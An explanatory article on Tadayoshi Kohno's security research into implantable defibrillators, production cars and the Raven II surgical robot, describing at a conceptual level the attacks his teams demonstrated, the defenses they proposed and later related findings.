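# Tadayoshi Kohno's security research on cars and surgical robots and its influence on policy

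## Kohno's research method and how cars and remote robots take commands

Tadayoshi Kohno is a computer security researcher known for experiments on cars, medical devices and other machines that can injure people when they go wrong. In 2010 and 2011, he and colleagues in Seattle and San Diego showed that an attacker could take over a production car through its own computers. In 2015, he and a robotics group at the University of Washington ran similar tests on the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. Both machines are cyber-physical systems, in which networked computers control physical movements, so whoever controls the computers also controls the car's brakes or the robot's surgical instrument.

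In 2003, Kohno took part in what he describes on his web page as the first academic security analysis of real electronic voting machine software. He finished his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego in 2006 and joined the University of Washington that year. In 2025 he left for Georgetown University, where he holds the McDevitt Chair in Computer Science, Ethics, and Society and a research professorship in the Center for Digital Ethics. He was also a founding co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which faculty from computer science, information science and law set up in 2013, according to the lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025). Kohno lists that post under both his current positions and his former ones, where he dates it 2014 to 2025, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

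Kohno's main partner in the car research was Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego half of the joint Center for Automotive Embedded Systems Security. Karl Koscher, then Kohno's doctoral student, worked on both car studies and later based his dissertation on them. On the surgical robot, Kohno worked with Howard Chizeck and Tamara Bonaci of the University of Washington's electrical engineering department.

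### The shared method

Kohno tries to look five, ten or fifteen years ahead. He said in Georgetown University's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown* that if his research succeeds, the public will probably never hear of it, because the threats will be gone before the technology spreads. The car group took the same approach. UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010) describes how the researchers first consider the risks of future vehicles, then test real examples of current technology, and then develop defenses.

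The team's tests follow a similar pattern across projects. The researchers obtain a real device and define a threat model, a description of what they assume an attacker knows, has and can reach. They attack the device where nobody can get hurt and record what it physically does. Afterwards they tell people who can fix the problem, and they publish without the details that would help someone repeat the attack. They have handled these last two steps somewhat differently from project to project.

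An early example is *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008), a study of a Medtronic implantable cardioverter defibrillator sold in the United States since 2003. Kohno was one of three faculty leads, with the computer scientist Kevin Fu and the cardiologist William Maisel. The defibrillator sits under the skin below the collarbone, with wires running to the heart. It paces the heart with small pulses and can give a large shock to restore a normal rhythm. Doctors use an external unit called a programmer to read its data and change its settings by radio, so the patient does not need surgery for every adjustment.

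The team tested the defibrillator outside the body and loaded it with invented patient data. Its threat model covered an attacker who had obtained a commercial programmer, one who recorded the radio exchange, and one who transmitted their own signals. The commercial programmers the team tried had no technical mechanism to restrict them to authorized staff. For the other two cases, the researchers used a software radio, a general-purpose radio whose signal processing runs on an ordinary computer.

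The defibrillator and its programmer exchanged the patient's name, date of birth and medical history without encryption. The researchers could change therapy settings, turn therapies off and make the device deliver a shock just by recording a programmer's transmissions and replaying them. This worked because the device lacked effective authentication, meaning it could not reliably check who had sent a message. The researchers also found that an attacker could keep the device's radio active, which might run down its non-rechargeable battery.

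A clinical programmer contains a strong magnet, which closes a switch in the implant when a doctor holds the programming head against the patient's chest. The team ran each replay attack with and without a magnet nearby, and the attacks succeeded both ways, so the switch did not block commands sent without a magnet.

Halperin and colleagues reported several limits to these results. The attacks worked from several centimeters away, and the researchers did not test longer distances. They replayed each recording only to the defibrillator involved in it. They typically repeated a transmission for several minutes and then checked the device's state, so they knew that at least one attempt had worked but not how many. The experiment is good evidence that this defibrillator would act on commands from an unauthorized transmitter, but it shows little about how reliably the attacks work or from how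 far away.

The same team built prototype defenses powered by the incoming radio signal, because draining the implant's battery would create a medical problem. One prototype sounded a warning when a security-sensitive event occurred, another used cryptography to check who was requesting access, and a third exchanged a cryptographic key through sound vibrations that the patient could feel.

Halperin and colleagues named the device's make and model but left out details that would have let readers repeat the attack. Contrary to the custom in their field, they described no scenarios in which an attacker harms a patient, and they noted that they knew of no patient injured by such an attack.

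In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues did not name the car's manufacturer. They described the car as a moderately priced sedan and wrote that they had disclosed their results to "relevant industry and government stakeholders". Bonaci, Herron and colleagues were more open in *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), where they named the Raven II, explained its weaknesses in some detail and thanked Applied Dexterity, the company that sells it, for its help. Thanking the company is weaker evidence of disclosure than the car researchers' explicit statement. But the Raven II was then a research platform at 12 universities, and publishing its flaws put far fewer people at risk than publishing those of a car on the road.

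A team that tests real devices can test very few of them. The defibrillator study used a single unit. The car group used two equivalent vehicles to make sure that its results did not come from an oddity of one car, and said that it could not judge how far the attacks would carry over to the same manufacturer's other models. Such experiments can establish that an attack is possible on a product that people use, but estimating how many other products share the weakness takes a different kind of study.

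An attack can be possible without being a present danger. In 2010 the car researchers told owners not to be "overly concerned", because the attacks took considerable skill and the researchers knew of nobody targeting cars. They addressed their "wake-up call" to the makers of future vehicles.

### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" to mean that a machine tolerates accidents, such as a worn part, electrical noise or a programmer's mistake, and "security" to mean that it withstands an adversary who is trying to make it fail. Halperin and colleagues illustrated the difference with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They studied failures that an attacker would cause deliberately, unlike the accidental ones in the Therac-25.

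Safety and security call for different reasoning. A safety engineer can estimate how often each part breaks, and if two safeguards rarely fail together, the design may be good enough. But an attacker studies both safeguards, finds the conditions under which they fail at once, and creates those conditions at will. Years of accident-free service are therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would withstand an attack.

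Safety and security sometimes conflict. An emergency room doctor may need to adjust an unconscious stranger's defibrillator, which is easier if any programming device can connect to it, but restricting access makes the defibrillator more secure. Bonaci and colleagues found a similar conflict in the robot's emergency stop (E-stop), a safety function that halts the arms when a command would move them too fast or out of bounds. An attacker could trigger it on purpose.

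Carmakers had long experience with safety but little reason to think about security. Checkoway and colleagues pointed out that before cars had network connections, anyone close enough to tamper with a car's systems could also do serious damage by physical means. An attacker could cut a brake line, for example, without knowing anything about software.

### How a car's control units share their messages

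Carmakers began putting computers in American production cars in the late 1970s, in response to clean-air law and rising gasoline prices. The early ones measured the oxygen in the exhaust and adjusted the fuel mixture accordingly. Their successors, electronic control units (ECUs), each run a function such as the engine, the brakes or the locks. Koscher (2014), in *Securing Embedded Systems*, cited an estimate of 50 to 70 ECUs in a luxury sedan. The more modest car in the 2011 experiments had fewer than 30.

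These functions depend on one another. Electronic stability control, for example, reads the speed of each wheel, the steering angle, the throttle position and several accelerometers, and adjusts engine torque and wheel speed to pull the car out of a skid. Early designs ran a dedicated wire between each pair of components that had to communicate. As the number of pairs grew, manufacturers moved to shared wiring, most often the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. The name refers to both the wiring and the message format.

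A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier and a few bytes of data. The identifier usually gives the type of message, such as wheel speed. Every unit on the bus receives every message, and its software acts on those with the identifiers it needs and ignores the rest.

The identifier also determines which message goes first when two units start transmitting at the same moment. Each unit sends its identifier one bit at a time while monitoring the wire, where a 0 overrides a 1. A unit that sends a 1 but detects a 0 stops and tries again later. The message with the lower identifier goes through undamaged, so designers give low numbers to urgent messages.

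The CAN format includes no proof of who sent a message. In diagnostic work the identifier may stand for a particular control unit, but another unit on the same bus can transmit the same number. Each message carries a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which lets receivers detect corruption by electrical noise. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger can calculate it as easily as a legitimate unit can.

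Most cars have more than one bus. A fast one may link the engine and other drivetrain components, while a slower one serves lights and doors. Manufacturers do not keep the two apart, although doing so looks like an obvious precaution, and Koscher used the door locks to explain why.

When a car laid out in this way crashes, sensors detect the impact and the airbags deploy. The doors should then unlock so that the occupants can get out or rescuers can get in. But crash detection is on the bus for safety-critical parts, and the locks are on the other bus with the lights and windows. A control unit connected to both buses has to relay the crash signal to the lock controller, which then unlocks the doors. If the car has a telematics unit, which links it to the outside by cellular network, that unit also uses the crash signal to place an emergency call and report the car's location.

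A car's lock controller takes requests from the door switches, the radio key and the telematics unit, such as when a service center unlocks the car remotely. Together, these features put a radio receiver, a cellular modem and the crash sensors on connected networks. Only the software in the units that join the buses limits what passes between them, and an attacker who can alter that software can remove the limit. Some telematics units, including General Motors' OnStar, connect directly to all of a car's important buses.

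Kohno and Savage's group at first assumed that manufacturers kept separate buses partly for security. In 2011 they corrected this assumption after industry experts told them that the reasons were often bandwidth and ease of integration.

A system's attack surface is all the channels through which an outsider can send it input. On a modern car these include the disc player, Bluetooth, the tire pressure sensors, the cellular link, and a diagnostic port under the dashboard, which US law requires and which gives direct access to the car's internal networks. The 2010 experiments started from that port, and the 2011 experiments tested whether an attacker could succeed without it.

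### How a teleoperated robot takes its commands

A driver's commands travel a few meters through wiring inside the car, while a teleoperated robot receives commands from a distant operator over a network that someone else may own. Surgeons in hospitals seldom depend on such a network, but researchers developed robots like the Raven II for battlefields, disaster areas and remote villages, where the connection might combine the public internet with a satellite or a drone.

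The Raven II has two arms, each with seven motorized axes that position, turn and close a surgical tool. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, which converts the movements into small messages, about a thousand a second, that specify how far the tool should move or turn and whether it should grip. The robot's computer runs a control cycle a thousand times a second, each time calculating the joint movements needed to follow the command, compensating for gravity and driving the motors. Video and haptic feedback, which reproduces a sense of touch, travel back to the console, and the surgeon uses them to correct the next movement. Because the surgeon is part of the control loop, a fault in the data traveling in either direction affects what the arms do next.

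Like many teleoperated systems, the Raven II sends its commands as datagrams, messages that are sent without waiting for confirmation. On an unreliable network, waiting for a lost message to be resent could stall the arm, whereas losing one command in a thousand barely affects a continuous motion. Each command is numbered in sequence, and the robot discards any that arrive out of order.

Longer disturbances make the robot harder to control. When the link is slow, the surgeon sees the instrument's earlier position and may keep pushing after it has reached its target. When many commands are lost, the arm moves in jerks. In one field trial, researchers set up the robot in the Mojave Desert and controlled it over the internet, with an unmanned aircraft relaying the signal over the last stretch. They found that delay, variation in delay, lost or out-of-order messages and device failures mattered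 most for reliable operation.

Bad weather or a crowded network can cause all of these by accident, but an attacker on the link can also cause them deliberately and choose when. Bonaci and colleagues thought an attack was most likely on the wireless part of the link nearest the robot, because staff would probably guard the console and the robot. There, an attacker might delay, change or replace the surgeon's commands. Tampering with the feedback would be harder because of the volume of video, but it would also be harder to notice, because every command would still come from the surgeon. A surgeon who responded correctly to a false picture could still injure the patient.

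## The 2010 and 2011 attacks on a production car

In 2010, Kohno and Savage's group tested how well an ordinary car would withstand an attacker who already had access to its internal network. They bought two 2009 cars of the same make and model and plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port under the dashboard. They wrote a program, CarShark, that recorded traffic on the CAN bus and could send its own messages.

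The tests moved in stages toward real driving. The researchers first took some control units out of the car and ran them on a bench. They then raised a whole car on jack stands and ran its driven wheels at 40 mph. The last tests took place on a decommissioned airport runway, for which Koscher thanks the city of Blaine, Washington. The driver wore a helmet, and colleagues in a chase car sent commands wirelessly to a laptop in the test car.

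### What the 2010 attacks did

The simplest attacks imitated the messages that control units send each other in normal driving. For example, the group controlled the speedometer by flooding the bus with false speed readings. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) describes one version that made the dial show 100 mph minus the car's real speed.

Imitating ordinary messages has limits. No ordinary message disables the brakes completely, for example, because normal operation never requires it. But mechanics need to operate individual parts to test them, so control units offer diagnostic services, which let a workshop tool override a part, read a unit's memory or replace its software. The researchers could discover nearly everything these services did by sending random data and watching how the car reacted.

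On the runway, the researchers released the brakes so that the car would not slow however hard the driver pressed the pedal. Another command locked the brakes unevenly. They also stopped the engine while the car was moving and kept it from restarting. They could display a false fuel level and messages of their choice on the instrument panel.

Tests on the runway also corrected a result from the jack stands, where the brake unit had accepted the researchers' commands without any check. On the runway, it rejected them above 5 mph unless the sender had first unlocked it with a key. The car did protect its most dangerous function, and the researchers would have missed this if they had tested only on jack stands. They got past the protection because they had already recovered the key.

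### Why the car's protections failed

To unlock a control unit, a workshop tool has to reply to a number sent by the unit with the matching key. The 2009 cars used 16-bit keys, which allow 65,536 possibilities, and a unit accepted one attempt every 10 seconds. Finding the right key by trying them all therefore took at most about 7.6 days, and half that on average. An attacker who already had access to the car's systems could try keys on all the units at once, so unlocking every unit would also take at most 7.6 days. The group removed the brake unit from one of its cars and found the key in about a day and a half.

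Longer keys would have fixed only part of the problem, because the control units also broke rules in the car's communication standard. The standard required units to refuse commands to stop communicating or replace their software when obeying would be unsafe. But the engine controller entered its reprogramming mode while the car was being driven on the runway, and the engine stopped. The telematics unit ran the challenge but never used the result, so it accepted new software from a sender who had not answered correctly.

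This failure mattered most because the telematics unit was connected to both of the car's internal networks. The standard treated the fast bus, which served the engine and brakes, as more trustworthy than the slow bus, which served parts such as the radio. It required any unit connected to both to accept new software only from the fast bus, so that a compromised radio could not reprogram the unit to reach the brakes. Of the car's two such units, the one that managed the body functions followed this rule, but the telematics unit could be reprogrammed from the slow bus. The researchers used it to relay messages from the slow bus to the brakes. A dishonest seller could therefore have given an attacker access to the brakes by selling the owner a compromised replacement radio.

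### The brake-line objection

Critics objected that someone who can plug a device into a car can also cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues called this criticism of their earlier work justifiable.

In the 2010 tests, the group showed that attack code could wait inside the telematics unit, act later and then erase itself. This partly answered the objection about physical access, because such an attack is harder to trace than a cut brake line, which leaves evidence for an investigator. But the attacker still needed to get at the car, so the 2011 study set out to remove that requirement. The group prepared an early version of the study in March 2011 for a National Academy of Sciences committee on electronic vehicle controls and unintended acceleration, according to CAESS's *FAQ*.

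### Three classes of access from outside

For the 2011 study, the researchers extracted the software from the units that received outside input and looked for errors by reading the code and running the units on a bench. They bought several replacement media and telematics units because failed attempts to insert code often left a unit unusable. They counted an attack as successful only if it gave them complete control of the car's computer systems, and they grouped the entry points by how close the attacker had to get to the car.

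An attacker with *indirect physical access* gets something harmful connected to or inserted into the car without touching the car. The group tested the device that dealers plug into the diagnostic port to service the car. It communicated with the workshop's computers by Wi-Fi and did not check who was sending it commands, so anyone on the workshop's network could take it over. The researchers installed code on it that infected each car a mechanic connected, and they wrote a version that spread by itself to other such devices in range. The same model of device served all of the manufacturer's current cars, so one workshop with poor security could have exposed many owners.

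*Short-range wireless access* requires a transmitter between 5 and 300 meters from the car, depending on the channel. Here the group examined Bluetooth, which the telematics unit used for hands-free calls. The unit's software copied incoming data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. Excess data can overwrite neighboring memory and cause the computer to run an attacker's code.

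To exploit this error, an attacker needed a device that was already paired with the car. The researchers showed that the driver's own phone would work if it had a malicious app on it. The car also responded to pairing requests when nobody inside had asked to pair a device, so an attacker nearby could guess the PIN. The researchers expected this to take about 10 hours on average, with the car running, and their three trials took about 15 minutes, 12.5 hours and 13.5 hours. That is slow for an attack on a particular driver, but they calculated that with a thousand cars leaving a parking garage, an attacker could expect to guess at least one PIN within a minute.

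*Long-range wireless access* works from more than a kilometer away, and over the cellular network from any distance. The telematics unit could exchange data with the manufacturer's call center during an ordinary voice call, using a modem that turned data into sound. The modem's software allowed much longer messages than the receiving program could hold, which again let an attacker run code. The unit asked callers to authenticate, but an error in the check made it accept certain wrong answers. A computer that called repeatedly passed the check after about 128 calls on average, and the driver saw no sign of it. The group also carried out the attack by dialing the car from an office phone and playing a recording into the mouthpiece.

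After gaining access, the researchers had the telematics unit connect to an internet chat server and wait for commands. They did this with two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent one command to both, and the cars responded simultaneously. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime, but the same channel could carry any message to any of a car's buses. The brake-line objection does not apply to this kind of attack, because cutting brake lines requires physical access to each car.

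Checkoway and colleagues looked at theft and eavesdropping but not terrorism by car, which they thought was too speculative to assess. In the theft test, the compromised telematics unit unlocked the doors, started the engine, released the gear lever and bypassed the immobilizer, which normally stops the engine from running without the right key. An accomplice then drove the car forward and backward, but went no further because the researchers did not want to break the mechanical steering lock. For eavesdropping, they recorded conversations through the hands-free microphone and had the car publish its location at intervals.

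The researchers rated the effort of developing the workshop attack as low, the Bluetooth attack as low to medium and the phone call attack as medium to high. Working out how the modem encoded its data was among the most demanding parts of the project and required signal processing skills that software security specialists seldom have. The ratings are an expert team's judgment of the effort needed to develop each attack, and repeating a finished attack would take far less.

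### Where the flaws lay

Nearly all the flaws found in 2011 occurred where code from one organization met code from another. One was in the code that connected the modem to the rest of the telematics unit, whose programmers had assumed that messages would always be short. The researchers found no flaw in the modem software itself, which came from a specialist company. The Bluetooth flaw was similarly in code written around a widely used Bluetooth library. A disc could also replace the media player's software, through a feature that the supplier seems to have left in by accident and the carmaker seems not to have known about.

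Checkoway and colleagues traced this pattern to how carmakers buy parts. A manufacturer writes specifications, suppliers deliver finished components, and the manufacturer assembles them. This works for mechanical parts, which engineers can measure on arrival. With software, each supplier tests its own component against the specification, but a dangerous assumption may not appear in any specification. Only the manufacturer sees the whole car, and it often lacks the source code, which suppliers guard as their main commercial advantage. Units that did the same job in different model years sometimes contained entirely different code because the contract had gone to another supplier.

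The diagnosis is based on a few flaws in one car, and errors at such boundaries are common in all software. But it explains why similar mistakes turned up in components from unrelated companies, which carelessness alone would not explain.

### Fixes and the problem of independent repair

The researchers acknowledged that their recommendations were conventional. Most would close off unnecessary access. A car should accept a Bluetooth pairing only after the driver has asked for one. An incoming call should only wake the telematics unit, which would then contact the manufacturer itself. The workshop device should authenticate whoever gives it commands.

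Checkoway and colleagues also made recommendations in case an attacker got in anyway. They advised programmers to check the length of incoming data and avoid functions known to be unsafe, and suppliers to remove leftover tools such as remote login programs, which had made their own work easier. They also recommended that a unit joining several buses accept new software only from the bus least exposed to the outside. They rejected the more drastic remedy of isolating the critical networks because too many of a car's functions depend on the connection.

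Diagnostic services posed a harder problem. Nobody needs them while a car is being driven, but locking them once the car leaves the factory would block independent garages that use them for repairs and owners who use them to tune their own cars. Congress was then considering a right-to-repair bill that would have required manufacturers to share diagnostic tools and information. The 2010 paper supported digitally signed software updates, which a control unit accepts only from an approved source. It acknowledged that even this could conflict with the bill's aims, since someone would have to decide which mechanics to approve.

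The group proposed a compromise in which an ordinary control unit could not issue diagnostic commands to another, and dangerous commands would require both authorization and physical access to the car. Garages could work mostly as before because they have physical access, which a distant attacker lacks. The proposal did not aim to stop an attacker with a laptop under the dashboard, since that person could also cut the brake lines. It would not by itself have stopped the workshop attack of 2011, in which the compromised device was plugged into the car.

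### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from one manufacturer's cars. The manufacturer built between 100,000 and 200,000 of the 2011 model in its year of manufacture. Its other models, which the researchers did not test, may share some of the flaws, since carmakers build many models on a few common platforms. In 2011 the researchers knew of no attack on a car outside research. Their "complete control" did not fully extend to steering, which was still largely mechanical in cars of that time.

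Later work narrowed some of these gaps. Foster and Koscher described weak unlocking schemes at more than one manufacturer and had broken into a popular type of plug-in device that reports driving data, for example to an insurer. They also noted that the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had partly controlled a car's steering by imitating its parking and lane-keeping systems. In 2015, researchers reached a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions remotely, which led to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

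### The same weaknesses in current cars

Researchers still find the 2010 weaknesses in newer technology. CAN XL, the latest version of the CAN standard, carries more data and adds security features, but its core rules for sending messages and handling errors retain every known security weakness of the older versions, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026). The team also found seven new flaws and confirmed them in commercial hardware. An attacker would first have to control a computer on the car's network, the same assumption that drew the brake-line objection in 2010. Few production cars use CAN XL yet, so its designers can still change it cheaply.

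Diagnostic services also remain a danger. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* (2026) reviews experiments in which these services made certain vehicles move or stop suddenly during driving, or cut off control of the steering and throttle. The challenges that protect these services can still be weak. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) cites a flaw reported in 2024 that made the challenges from a Nissan Altima's blind-spot sensor predictable.

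Bluetooth has remained a way into cars. PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian firm, found a flaw called PerfektBlue that let an attacker run software on a car's infotainment unit after pairing a phone with it. The firm told McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, that the flaw has since been fixed. Its operations director also said that checking every line of every supplier's code is practically impossible, a difficulty much like the one Checkoway and colleagues described in 2011.

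It is less certain how often an attacker who controls the infotainment unit can then reach the brakes. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) reports two successful attacks that began in that unit, but it describes access to the brakes or steering as a likely consequence and does not demonstrate it. Published studies also tend to report successful attacks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) examined ten studies, all of which had broken their targets, and pointed out that the sample lacks designs able to resist such attacks. Studies like these show that the old weaknesses persist in some cars, but they cannot show what share of cars have them.

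The largest change since 2011 is that an attacker may not need to attack the car itself. Early in 2026, two researchers broke into the servers that two carmakers use to communicate with their vehicles, according to *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026). They could unlock and start any of the companies' connected cars in several regions until the flaws were patched. Checkoway and colleagues had imagined a thief who compromised cars one by one and then searched among them for valuable models. A thief with access to the manufacturer's server would not need to compromise each car first.

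Researchers at the University of Gothenburg warn that security gaps have moved from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services. McRae (2026) reports in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that more than a third of connected-car software flaws come from these outside services. That is a large share, given that such services barely figured in the 2011 study, but most of the flaws may still be in the car itself.

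Criminals have been slower than researchers to attack cars through software. PCA's head of intelligence told McManus that most of these flaws still appear only in research, perhaps because criminals lack the means or would earn too little. But in 2023, thieves stole a security researcher's car by reaching the wiring behind a headlight and using it to control the car's electronics. They had physical access to the car, as critics in 2010 had assumed an attacker would.

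## The 2015 attacks on the Raven II surgical robot

Kohno's group had tested cars that people were already driving, but with the Raven II, the researchers could look for weaknesses before anyone used the machine on a patient. The Raven II was a research robot that received commands over ordinary computer networks, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it for clinical use. Approved surgical robots typically stood in the same room as the surgeon and used a secure wired connection, and the University of Washington acknowledged in its announcement that this would make the attacks much harder. The findings therefore concern remote surgery, which was still mostly experimental in 2015.

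The researchers connected the surgeon's console to the robot through a network hub and plugged an attacking computer into the same hub. As in the 2010 car study, they assumed the attacker was already on the network and did not test how hard gaining access would be.

### Attack classes and attacker positions

Bonaci and colleagues sorted the attacks by their effect on the surgeon. In *intention modification*, the attacker changes, delays or drops the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In *intention manipulation*, the commands arrive intact, but the attacker alters the video or touch feedback, so the surgeon responds to false information. In *hijacking*, the attacker makes the robot do something other than what the surgeon commands.

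The attacker could occupy one of two positions. A *network observer* listens to the traffic between the console and the robot and adds false messages, but the two still communicate directly. A *network intermediary* sits between them, so every message passes through the attacker's computer. The researchers acted as an intermediary to interfere with the surgeon's commands and as an observer to take over the robot. They did not test false video or touch feedback.

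### Moving blocks under attack

Twenty engineering and computer science students, aged 19 to 28, used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard exercise for training surgeons. Researchers in this field often use students because earlier work found that surgeons and other people do about equally well on simple robotic tasks once they are proficient.

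Each result comes from only some of the 20 students. The completion times under delay are from three students, the difficulty ratings under delay from ten, and the results for altered commands from five.

Without added delay, the three students took 46 seconds on average. Across the six kinds of delay for which Bonaci and colleagues published times, they took about 310 seconds, nearly seven times as long. In the paper's text, Bonaci and colleagues put the increase at five times and do not explain the difference. They also describe a delay varying between 100 and 250 milliseconds as apparently the most severe, but the average time was longer when the delay varied between 300 and 700 milliseconds (535 seconds against 387). Individual results varied too much to show which delay was worse. With the delay of 100 to 250 milliseconds, one student finished in 87 seconds and another in 555.

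Lost commands, as well as late ones, may have affected the students' times. The researchers delayed each message by a separate random amount, so a later command could overtake an earlier one, and the robot discards commands that arrive out of order. The group also tested constant delays but did not publish the completion times for those tests, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

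The ten students who rated the tasks found them harder with delay than without it, and the difference was statistically significant. The sample was too small to show which kind of delay was hardest.

The robot tolerated scattered command losses better than losses in blocks. When the attacker dropped individual commands at random, the robot became difficult to use at a loss rate of about 55 percent, because grasping was hard, and almost unusable at 90 percent. When the attacker dropped 100 consecutive commands at a time, about a tenth of a second of movement, the robot remained generally operable only up to a loss rate of about 20 percent, though it moved in jerks. The researchers described how the robot handled at these loss rates but did not report task scores.

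In the next test, the researchers, acting as the attacker, rewrote the commands to change the size of movements, reverse the grip so that the tool opened when it should have closed, and swap or invert the arms' movements. Changing the grip in even one message could disrupt the task. Changes in position were the least noticeable as long as they stayed within the robot's permitted range.

All five students finished the task and adapted to each change within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the arms' movements were inverted. Their average rating of the task's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 7, rose only from 4.4 to 5.2, and one student seems not to have noticed the attack. But when the researchers combined several changes at random, students dropped blocks, moved the arms out of bounds or triggered the emergency stop. The students also knew that attacks might come. Dropping a rubber block does no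 harm, but a surgeon holding an instrument inside a patient might do serious damage in the second it takes to adapt.

### Taking over the robot and keeping it stopped

The hijacking attack exploited a feature that helped the robot work over unreliable networks. Commands were numbered, and because some were always lost, the robot accepted small gaps in the numbering and continued from the latest command it had received. It also accepted correctly formatted commands from any source. An attacker who had observed the current number could therefore send a command with a slightly higher one. The robot treated the gap as ordinary loss, carried out the command, and then discarded the surgeon's real commands as out of date.

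The same weakness let the attacker misuse the emergency stop (E-stop). A single false command to move too fast or out of bounds stopped the robot, and the researchers kept the operators from restarting it by sending such commands repeatedly. The attack required no skill in controlling the arms because it triggered the robot's own safety function.

Designers cannot solve the problem by removing the E-stop, because that would leave patients and staff exposed to ordinary faults. They can ensure that only the surgeon's commands reach the function, but an attacker can still stop the robot without forging a command by making it lose too many messages. Stopping is also a less satisfactory safe state for a surgical robot than for a factory machine, because a patient may be partway through an operation.

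### What encryption would fix

Bonaci and colleagues proposed encrypting and authenticating the traffic between console and robot. Staff at both ends could agree on a secret key by phone or text message, outside the network under attack. To estimate the computing resources needed, the researchers encrypted the data on an intermediary computer with a four-core 2.5 GHz processor. Memory use rose by about 3,000 KB on average, processor use did not rise noticeably, and longer keys made no significant difference.

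Almost any modern computer can handle that load. But the researchers did not run the encryption on the robot or the console, and they did not report how much delay it added. Delay matters more than memory here because the robot runs a control cycle every millisecond.

Authentication would let the robot detect altered commands and reject those that did not come from the surgeon, which would prevent the takeover and the forged emergency stops. An intermediary could still delay or drop messages, even if it could not read them.

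The paper also recommended checking each command's checksum, which the communication standard already included. This would have caught the alterations the researchers made, but a forger can recalculate the checksum, as on a car's CAN bus. The more useful suggestions were to cap the rate at which the robot carries out commands, so that a sudden burst could not jerk the arms, and to raise an alarm when two streams of commands appear at once.

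The researchers' main concern was that encrypting everything the robot sends back, including video, would slow the feedback too much, because the robot sends far more data than it receives. They therefore made authenticating every message their minimum requirement for a robot on a public network, but warned that authenticating the video might also be too slow.

The Washington group also worked on recognizing the person at the controls. Surgeons differ in how much force they apply and how they move the tools, and the researchers hoped to turn these habits into an "operator signature" that would reveal when somebody else had taken over. *Security and Privacy of Biomedical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonaci, 2015), a dissertation with Kohno on its reading committee, develops this idea alongside "haptic passwords", which identify people by how they perform a task with a touch-feedback device. Such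 a system could detect an impostor who had stolen the encryption key, which encryption alone cannot do.

### Flooding the network

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable, usually by flooding it with traffic. Encryption does not prevent this, because junk messages take up the network's capacity even if the robot rejects them all. Bonaci, Yan and colleagues measured the effect in a companion study, *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems*.

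Six students each completed 12 trials, moving five small cylinders from wells to pegs in each trial. The trials combined two peg thicknesses, two distances and three conditions: no attack, intermediate flooding and severe flooding. The researchers set the intermediate level at the least flooding that had a noticeable effect and the severe level at the most that did not trigger the robot's emergency stop.

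The average time rose from 4.8 seconds without an attack to 6.5 seconds with intermediate flooding and 7.0 seconds with severe flooding, an increase of almost half. The students also gave each trial four difficulty ratings, with a maximum total of 28. The average total rose from 8.9 to 13.3 and then to 15.1.

The paper's most striking number is much larger. It comes from Fitts' law, an empirical formula from 1954 for how long people take to reach a target:

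T = a + b log₂(1 + D/W)

T is the movement time, D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the task's index of difficulty, measured in bits, and it rises as the target gets farther away or narrower. The constant a is the time that does not depend on difficulty, which in this task includes gripping and releasing the cylinder. The slope b is the extra time for each additional bit. Its inverse, 1/b, is an index of performance in bits per second.

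This index fell from 9.2 without an attack to 8.6 with intermediate flooding and 0.9 with severe flooding. Bonaci and colleagues interpreted this as a more than tenfold drop in performance, although the students took less than 50 percent longer.

The discrepancy arises because the index is the inverse of the fitted slope, so a small error in a slope close to zero changes the index greatly. Without an attack, the slope was only 0.11 seconds per bit, so hard targets took barely longer than easy ones. A slope of 0.05 gives an index of 20 and a slope of 0.2 gives an index of 5, yet the times they predict across the tasks in this experiment differ by only about a quarter of a second.

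There were too few data to estimate the slope reliably. Before fitting the line, the researchers discarded times more than half a standard deviation above the average or more than one standard deviation below it, a rule that would remove nearly half of normally distributed times. Fitting the published averages for all six students, with nothing discarded, gives slopes of about −0.41, 0.01 and 0.42. The corresponding indices are −2.4, more than 100 and 2.4 bits per second, which make no sense as measures of performance.

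The order of the trials helps explain the negative slope. The researchers chose the order to cancel out practice effects, but every student did all the thin-peg trials before the thick-peg ones. The students therefore had more practice by the time they reached the thick pegs, which were harder because they left less room inside the cylinder. The average time in trials without an attack fell from 5.3 seconds in the first to 4.4 in the last, even though the last task was the hardest of the four.

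The paper also contradicts itself about which pegs were harder. One table gives the higher difficulty values to the thick pegs, as the formula requires, and another gives them to the thin pegs. Other performance figures in the second table match the values in the first, so the swap is probably a labeling mistake rather than a calculation error.

The completion times and ratings are better evidence than the index. They show that flooding made a simple task slower and harder for six people, but they could still finish it.

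Bonaci and colleagues reviewed the usual defenses against flooding and found that each is poorly suited to a remote robot. Filters that look for known attack patterns fail if the attacker floods the network with copies of a genuine command. Diverting all traffic away from the target also cuts off the surgeon. Sending traffic through an inspection center preserves the genuine messages but may delay them too much. They suggested combining filters with continuous network monitoring but did not test the combination.

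### Detecting harmful commands inside the robot

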